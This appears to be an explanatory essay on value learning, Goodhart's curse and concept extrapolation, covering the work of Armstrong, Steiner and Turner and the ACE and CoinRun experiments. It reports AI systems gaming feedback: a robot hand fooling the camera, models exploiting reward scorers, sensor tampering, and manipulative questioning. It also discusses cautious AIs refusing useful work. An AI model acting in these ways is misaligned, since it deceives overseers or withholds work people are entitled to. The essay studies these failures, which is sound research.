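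Armstrong proposes monitoring the features that usually accompany success. For example, an AI might have seen surgeons remove tumours and know how much cancer was left after each operation. It could copy the surgeons with a scalpel, remove the tumours more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which also gets rid of the cancer. To tell the laser from the acid, the AI finds out what else distinguishes successful operations from unsuccessful ones. Patients whose operations succeed tend to survive for years, pay more tax, thank the surgeon and, because they live longer, develop dementia more often. The AI then removes as much cancer as it can while keeping these features in their usual ranges, which allows the laser but rules out the acid.

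The AI would also preserve the bad features, for example by causing the usual amount of pain and not reducing the risk of dementia. Armstrong would therefore have it ask people which features it may change, make small changes at first, and stop when features that normally occur together start to occur separately. It might reduce pain as long as patients with less pain also had better lives in other ways, but stop well before keeping them drugged and cheerful all day. Armstrong thinks people could set these limits more easily than they could choose q for a quantilizer. The method has no proof of safety, and it depends on the AI noticing the relevant features. For example, the AI might not rule out the acid if nobody had recorded whether patients survived.

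Aspiration-based designs limit optimization by giving the AI a target range for its expected score instead of telling it to maximize that score. If its model of the world is accurate and the range is attainable, the AI can meet the target, and it can choose a safer way of doing so. But a method that earns a modest score can still be harmful, so most of the safety has to come from how the AI chooses among the methods that meet the target.

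Members of SatisfIA, a research project on these designs, simulated an agent that shops for a household with a fixed budget. The agent has only rough estimates of how much the household values each product. When those estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.7, the agent did best on average by choosing the spending plan it rated highest. When they were off by a factor of about 20, the plans in its top 5% got sharply worse towards the very top, so it would have done better to aim for the 95th percentile. The researchers expect that an agent that knew the size of its errors and corrected for them would avoid this problem while still maximizing. Aiming lower is therefore most useful when nobody knows how bad the estimates are, but in that case it is also hard to decide how low to aim.

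### Steiner's four tests

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner looks for four things in a proposal for safe AI. It should respond to the full breadth of what people value, let them express their meta-preferences, be cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar states, and avoid obvious harms. Steiner applies these tests informally to three broad approaches.

| Approach | Breadth of values | Meta-preferences | Caution | Obvious harms |
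|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human supervision | People can give feedback on almost anything, but may have little useful to say about a complicated plan | Uncertain, since the AI may never learn to reason as people want | Usually good, but depends on people noticing problems | Very good while people understand what the AI is doing |
| Limiting the AI's effects | Left to other methods | People can adjust the settings, but only within a narrow range | Good, at a heavy cost if people want large changes | Little protection against harms in familiar situations |
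| Imitating human reasoning | Good | Covers a limited but important set | Relies on imitated human judgment | Better than people, which Steiner considers faint praise |

Supervision works by making it harder for an AI to fake good results than to produce them. The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before handing over a fish. But in one experiment, people training a robot hand to pick up a ball gave it good ratings for merely moving between the camera and the ball. Steiner thinks tools for examining an AI's internal workings could help, but expects this examination to get harder as the AI's model of the world gets more complicated.

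Steiner objects to combining the approaches by using limits on side effects for caution and supervision to catch obvious harms. Steiner argues that people have meta-preferences about how the whole AI works, so every component has to respond to them, not just a separate one designed for that purpose. For example, people can change λ in an AI that uses attainable utility preservation, but they can't use λ to tell it that they object to measuring side effects in this way.

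Steiner uses "imitation" to mean copying how people think, not just what they do, while thinking faster, for longer and somewhat better. Steiner thinks this does well on the tests if somebody can achieve it. The main worry is that the AI may have to become less human-like to compete with other systems. A large organization of simulated human reasoners might also behave in ways that none of its members would endorse. Somebody also still has to decide what counts as better reasoning, which is again a question about meta-preferences.

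### Would a capable agent exploit its own mistakes?

People who argue for limiting an AI's search usually assume that a powerful optimizer will find and exploit the flaws in its own values. Turner questions this. Turner's brother presumably cares about Turner imperfectly, yet Turner expects that a future under a superintelligent version of the brother would contain much that Turner values. That expectation would be wrong if strong optimization turned every small error in values into a disaster.

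Turner accepts the statistics behind Goodhart's curse, but points out that the curse affects an agent that rates every option and picks the highest-rated one. Turner wouldn't choose among a vast number of plans for a brother's future this way, knowing that it would be foolish. Likewise, an agent with decent but imperfect values need not search for the plans most likely to fool its own judgment.

Turner imagines Yudkowsky replying that evolution built people to care about their relatives, that people don't search hard enough to meet the worst forms of the curse, and that AIs will be different. Turner answers that evolution explains where this kind of caring came from, but not why it survives in a world so unlike the one in which it evolved. Turner later called the presentation of this argument somewhat confused. Steiner similarly hopes that an AI that deserved people's trust would look at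 the strange situations where models of their values break down and "then not go there".

Turner's objection is a good answer to the claim that any imperfection is fatal. It is a weaker argument for doing without limits, because nobody has seen how a loving brother would act with superhuman power, and imagining it is weak evidence. An AI can also exploit flaws without searching for them. In the experiments with reward models, training reinforced whatever scored well, so the language models didn't have to look for answers that would fool the scorer. Developers would have to train an agent like Turner's somehow, and a training process that selects for high scores could find flaws even if the agent itself avoids searching for them.

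## What caution costs and how agreement might be extended

An AI that stays close to what people already trust will be of limited use if they built it to do something new. Suppose researchers ask one for a drug that stops ageing. The drug would change pensions, marriage, prison sentences and how long judges serve. Nobody has lived in such a world, so models of a person's values that agree about ordinary life may disagree about it, and a cautious AI might refuse to develop the drug. Large political reforms raise the same difficulty.

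### When every option is unfamiliar

A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that sometimes every option is out of distribution, because the future differs from the past, especially when people want AIs to invent new technologies. If every available future is strange, an AI can't do what Steiner hopes and stay out of strange situations.

The reader did agree that people's judgments are especially unreliable in situations that somebody selected to make them go wrong. The earlier example of 1,000 strange options shows how much selection matters. If an AI picks one of those options at random, models A and B will typically disagree about it by about 11 points, and either rating is equally likely to be higher. If it picks the option that A rates highest, A's rating will exceed B's by about 32 points on average. An AI that has to choose among unfamiliar options can therefore limit the disagreement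 by not picking the one that a single model rates highest. The models will still typically disagree more than they did about familiar options, where the typical gap was only about one point.

The models can also agree about a new option. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes a continuum from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in the basic concepts people use to describe the world. A safe vaccine against a new virus is near the first end, because almost any model of almost anybody will favour it. The drug that stops ageing is probably somewhere in the middle, because the models may agree about healthy knees at 90 but disagree about judges who are 400 years old.

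### Choosing a default

Several cautious methods compare each option with a default, which is often doing nothing. But doing nothing isn't neutral if the world is changing anyway. Suppose a river will flood a town within 20 years, and two acceptable models of a resident's values rate the possibilities as follows.

| Possibility | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The town as it is today | 10 | 10 |
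| Do nothing, and the flood comes | 2 | 2 |
| Build a wall that hides the river | 9 | 6 |
| Move the town uphill | 5 | 8 |

If the default is the town as it is today, nothing passes the unanimity rule, including doing nothing. If the default is what happens when the AI does nothing, both the wall and the move pass. If the council has already approved the wall and the default includes that plan, the AI can't switch to moving the town, because moving scores lower than the wall under model A. Somebody has to choose the default, because the two models' ratings don't determine it.

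A default based on inaction also depends on a forecast. The worse the AI expects things to go if it does nothing, the more plans will look like improvements under every model. An AI that greatly overestimated the danger of floods could judge almost any plan to be better than inaction under every model.

Competition between developers adds to the problem. If one company's AI rejects plans the models disagree about and a rival's AI doesn't, the rival may do more for its customers and win more of them. The rival's AI can also create unfamiliar conditions by itself, in which case the cautious company has lost business without getting the benefit of its caution. *Value generalisation 2*, a post proposing research into how AIs could extend human values to new cases, offers a more hopeful view of the market, arguing that people will use an aligned AI in more situations, give it more resources and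 let it run for longer. This seems plausible for mistakes that customers notice and suffer from themselves, but less so for harms that fall on other people or take decades to appear.

### Hidden heavens and hells

Caution would cost less if nothing good lay where the models diverge. Steiner denies that a heavenworld is hidden there. Such a world would seem strange and bad at first, and would still seem bad after people had examined it closely, thought about it in the abstract and built tools to help them understand it, but would really be the best world of all. Steiner holds that if a future is good, it is good for reasons people can understand, at least eventually and with help. If it still seems bad after all that work, somebody has probably made a mistake.

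Steiner's heavenworld reverses an idea from Armstrong (2019). *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* asks whether a world could be terrible by people's own values in a way that nobody could explain to them. A powerful AI could presumably build a world whose terrible parts were too complicated to describe. But Armstrong argues that a trustworthy AI could still summarize what was wrong by naming the violated value and explaining how it follows from what people care about. If even this were impossible, it would be hard to see how the world violated their values, since those values come from the people themselves.

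One commenter suggested a counterexample in which animals, small children and dying people feel pain far worse than any on Earth but can't report it, so the world looks normal. Armstrong answered that the commenter had just described it. The commenter then compared hellworlds with Gödel's theorem, which shows that some true statements can't be proved in a given formal system, and Armstrong admitted fearing something similar.

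Moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, can reject the argument's last step. If goodness doesn't come from people, a world could be wonderful for reasons no human can understand, and models of human values might diverge there only because of that lack of understanding. A cautious AI could then be avoiding some of the best outcomes. Steiner answers that ethics differs from physics. Physicists can be wrong about something outside themselves, which may be too complicated for them ever to understand. On this view, people change their minds about ethics because they live and grow, not because they discover an objective truth. A critic replied that the digits of pi don't depend on anyone's wishes, and that whether someone acted rightly may also have an answer that doesn't depend on that person.

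Steiner's answer assumes what the realist denies. Still, realism doesn't help an AI choose among strange worlds. The same critic conceded that we have no reason to think a strange world is good just because it might be. A realist who can't tell which strange worlds are good has more reason than Steiner to keep investigating, but hardly more reason to go to one.

Another commenter raised a difficulty that doesn't require realism. In the commenter's example, two populations differ by one gene. After long reflection, the first believes that the people we imagine have moral status, and that human minds should be altered to stop creating them. The second thinks imaginary people don't matter and finds the alteration repugnant. Each population would therefore find the other's ideal world horrifying. The commenter argued that agreement among existing people is not much comfort, because they are a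 tiny sample of the minds that could have existed.

Most of what we might lose through caution is probably more ordinary than an indescribable heavenworld. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong mentions the American declaration that all men are created equal, a principle that leads fairly directly to votes for women. At the time, acceptable models of a signatory's values would probably have disagreed about women voting, because one could follow the stated principle and another the obvious intention. An AI that waited for the models to agree, with existing law as its default, would have left women without the vote. People could already describe women voting, so Steiner's argument against heavenworlds doesn't show that this kind of loss is small.

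### Extending old principles to new cases

People often extend a concept by asking why they cared about it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death came with it. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. When doctors learned to restart hearts, people generally switched to brain death as the definition, and they might switch again if doctors learned to rebuild brains. In making these changes, people seem to follow a meta-preference that the definition should track the permanent loss of a person.

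*Reward splintering for AI design* lists other meta-preferences that could serve a similar purpose, including consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. It considers whether people who can't form new memories can be truly happy. Someone only describing the world could define happiness either way. But if an AI's job is to increase happiness, a definition that excludes these people would let it freely sacrifice their happiness to other goals. Respect for the individual is a strong reason to include them, and a much weaker reason to include a program that prints "I am happy" forever.

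Meta-preferences won't always select one answer. Armstrong says that people distilled the idea of legal equality from feelings about fairness that vary with how a situation is described. If they started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at a different ideal. The ideal is also easier to apply because humans are clearly distinct from other animals, which might not be the case if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to avoid creating borderline cases that would undermine a principle people value.

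Where several extensions remain, Armstrong would mix them conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of the things valued under each one. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between liberty and comfort. One model gives liberty three-quarters of the weight, and another gives it one-quarter. If value is proportional to effort, the best plan is to spend everything on liberty under the first model and everything on comfort under the second. If value grows with the logarithm of effort, the best splits between liberty and comfort are 75 to 25 and 25 to 75. Under either model, an even split is then only about as bad as losing 12% of the effort.

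The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that mixing fails when two extensions are exact opposites, such as wanting a high bank balance forever and wanting a high one only until some date, then a low one. Armstrong agreed, but would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it. This is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour alone can't supply.

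### Small steps and feedback

Agreement can also spread when people try something and report back. In the days-off example, it took about 64 reports from years with five extra days to tell models A and B apart. If the person tries a year with 15 extra days, A rates it 15 and B rates it 12.75. That gap is more than twice the typical error in one report, so a single report is slightly more informative than the earlier 64 combined. Both models rate 15 days well above five, so a cautious AI could propose the experiment.

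This works because the person can easily go back. But many large changes are hard to reverse, and people may change along the way. The conspiracy theorist Bob would approve of each further step once he had taken the first few. Even honest explanations can have this effect if they are long enough. Armstrong asks whether anybody could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. A commenter thought the lecture would mainly change people's views about how to get what they want. Armstrong replied that people often have no basic value on a question until somebody presents it, and then form one that depends on the wording.

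An AI that can predict people's answers can also choose its questions to get the answers it wants. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes having people label some questions as manipulative, so that the AI can learn to avoid similar ones. But a capable enough AI could find an innocent-looking question that leads to any answer, including answers about which questions are manipulative. It could then learn nothing more from people's answers and would have to extend their values by its own judgment, perhaps with extra caution.

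An AI may also fail to request guidance when it should. Researchers often have a program request labels for the cases it is least sure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows why this fails if the program has learned a misleading correlation. The correlation makes the program confident about the cases it gets wrong, so it never requests labels for them.

### Concept extrapolation step by step

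Armstrong's approach tries to avoid this by having the AI deliberately look for rival interpretations. Concept extrapolation, Armstrong's proposed response to model splintering, means extending a concept or goal beyond the situations in which an AI learned it while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

In the version that *Reward splintering for AI design* sets out, the AI first collects reward functions that fit its labelled examples. It gives each one, R(i), a weight w(i), which is larger if the function is simpler and fits better. It then checks whether the differences between them matter. Let M(R) be the highest expected reward the AI could get if R were its goal. The measure of splintering is

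Σ w(i) M(R(i)) − M(Σ w(i) R(i))

The first term is the most the AI could achieve on average if it optimized each function separately, and the second is the most it could achieve for the weighted mixture. Suppose the two days-off models have equal weights. If the AI can give up to 50 extra days, giving all 50 is best under both models and under the mixture, so the measure is zero. The models still assign different values to those days, but the measure ignores disagreements that don't affect what the AI should do. If the AI can give up to 150 days, the models' separate maximum values are 150 and 25, which average 87.5. The mixture reaches its maximum value of 50 at 100 days, so the measure is 87.5 minus 50, or 37.5.

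Once the measure passes some threshold, the AI becomes conservative, for example by giving most weight to the lowest ratings. It also asks people for information, choosing questions that best distinguish between reward functions that are hard to satisfy together. People's answers become new labelled examples, and the process repeats.

The AI also needs some way to find the rival functions. Armstrong describes a set of images in which each shows either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but hundreds of others, such as the upper left curve of one zero, would also be enough to classify every image. Unlabelled images show which features matter. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if many new images have a zero above a one, and between left and right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right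 half of another.

### Experiments with ambiguous training data

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced a simple test called HappyFaces. In the training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every other face has "SAD". A program that learns to sort these images could be using either the expressions or the words, and the two methods give different answers only when they conflict, as with a smiling face marked "SAD". The designers might have wanted either kind of program, so the test is whether an algorithm can produce both and then ask a person which one was intended.

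In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this with an agent that acts. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent kept running right and ignored the coin unless it was in the way.

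Their alternative used ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which belongs to Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand wall and getting the coin. One version pursued the average of the two. In another, a person looked at two pictures, one for each goal, and picked the right one, and the agent then trained on the new levels using its own estimate of that goal as the reward.

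| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at all times, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

A single choice between two pictures added about six percentage points, and pursuing both goals helped even without that choice. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although Armstrong and colleagues present this as solving the CoinRun problem. They don't give a score for an agent trained with the coin in random places, so it is hard to tell how many of those levels were just difficult. Pursuing both goals also works well here partly because the agent can pick up the coin and then run to the wall, so the goals hardly conflict.

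More varied training can prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But someone had to know in advance that the coin's position needed to vary. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the training settings don't vary the misleading features in distinguishable ways, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right feature. A few very different settings can help more than many similar ones.

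The image version of ACE, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), trains several classifiers that must all fit the labelled images. It then finds the unlabelled images on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently about those, leaving them free to agree about the rest. The user has to assume a minimum rate of disagreement.

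ACE's accuracy depends heavily on how often its classifiers are assumed to disagree. One test used photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them against a matching background. For the kind of photograph it handled worst, ordinary training was right 51% of the time. ACE was right 71% of the time when the researchers assumed the classifiers would disagree on at least half of the new images, but only 54% when they assumed at least a tenth. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the rate of disagreement, but call it somewhat ad hoc.

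They also tested ACE on a problem closer to AI safety, in which an AI may tamper with sensors to make a bad outcome look good. ACE learned from cases with trustworthy sensors, then had to separate real successes from faked ones. On one of two tasks, it came within one percentage point of the best method. On the other, it fell short of the best method but clearly beat the remaining methods, which, unlike ACE, used the sensor readings from the suspect cases.

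Daniels and colleagues warn that classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* finds that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the choice of unlabelled data. So the new situations an AI considers will partly determine which disagreements about human values it finds.

### How much people would have to answer

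Choosing between rival interpretations can be cheap. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which describes an earlier method like ACE, gives the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to pick the best of N classifiers with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best classifier and the runner-up. With two classifiers, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, about 35 labels are enough. With 10,000 classifiers and the same gap, the number rises only to about 103. But Steiner imagines 10,000 models of a person that mostly overlap. If the best were only one percentage point better than the next, the formula would require about 258,000 labels. An AI could manage with far fewer by asking about the cases where the models differ, provided that people know the answers.

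*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies ties, which are judgments that two options are equally good. If an annotator says that a long answer and a short one are equally good, that is evidence against rewarding length. When a misleading correlation reversed, a small, carefully chosen set of ties improved accuracy more than a larger random set did. The method assumes that somebody has already collected reliable ties.

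Language models have far more information about people than these classifiers do, but they may still miss what matters in a new situation. *Value generalisation 2* reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was given a disguised version of the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. The prompt described the chicken only as a small, pale, slightly stupid "fellow". The model recognized the similarity to the story but still took the fellow for a human. This is weak evidence, because it is one prompt and most human readers would probably make the same assumption.

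The author also acknowledges a risk in this research. An AI that is better at extending values to new cases will probably be better at extending factual concepts too, which would make it more capable in general. The author would accept that risk now, while AIs are weaker, because an AI without this ability could become very powerful without being aligned.

### Steiner's unsolved problems

*Goodhart: Endgame* ends with a list of problems that value learning has to solve, each of which blocks at least one way of extending agreement.

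| Problem | What it blocks | Work that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agent-shaped models of people inside an AI's model of the world | Concept extrapolation, which needs rival accounts of a person to compare | ACE finds rival readings of labels, a much simpler task |
| Comparing preferences across models that describe the world differently | Measuring splintering and mixing the results | Armstrong has a general formalism but isn't sure it is useful |
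| Learning meta-preferences and using them to change how the AI learns | Extending principles to new cases | Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's preferences cover changes in themselves |
| How simple an AI's starting point can be | Any method that learns from correction | Language models start with a great deal of human writing |
| What feedback the AI needs, and how to make it practical | Small steps, and choosing between interpretations | The single choice in CoinRun, and selected ties |
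| How to plan with inferred values, especially if the AI can alter its own hardware | Acting on whatever the AI has learned | The CoinRun agent planned with two inferred goals, but couldn't alter its hardware |

Work on feedback has gone furthest, at least in cases where a person can recognize the right answer when they see it. Meta-preferences seem much harder to handle. Steiner notes that language models are good at stating them, but that it is hard for a model to change how it represents someone based on a written description of how that person wants to be represented. None of the experiments with ACE tests this, because a person who picks the picture with the coin chooses a goal but doesn't influence how the agent came up with the two candidates.

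### The upload question

Even if all these methods worked, they might not settle Steiner's question of how good destructive uploading would be for a person. In this procedure, a machine scans the person's brain in complete detail, destroying it, and a computer then simulates the brain. Similar people might disagree, and one person might answer differently after reading the same books in another order.

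Concept extrapolation would probably find the two main interpretations. So far, having the same living brain and having the same memories and character have always gone together, like the faces and the words in HappyFaces. An upload has the same memories and character without the same living brain. The AI could explain this clearly and ask which one matters, but people may not have an answer.

Uploading someone wouldn't settle the question either. The upload would presumably remember being the original person and report that everything was fine. Both interpretations predict that report, so it isn't evidence for either, and the original person can't come back to compare. Meta-preferences might conflict too. Respect for the individual could mean letting each person decide, but someone who is undecided still needs an answer.

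Caution carries risks too. Suppose a patient has a month to live and the scan has to happen today. Refusing the scan gives up a whole further life if the upload would be the same person, while going ahead takes away the patient's last month if it wouldn't be. If refusal is the default, the unanimity rule blocks the scan to protect that month, however long the upload might live.

Steiner suggests that how people feel about such a decision might depend more on whether they trust the AI's moral authority than on whether they can answer the question themselves. That trust would have to depend on how the AI had learned to reason about people, and therefore on the problem of meta-preferences.
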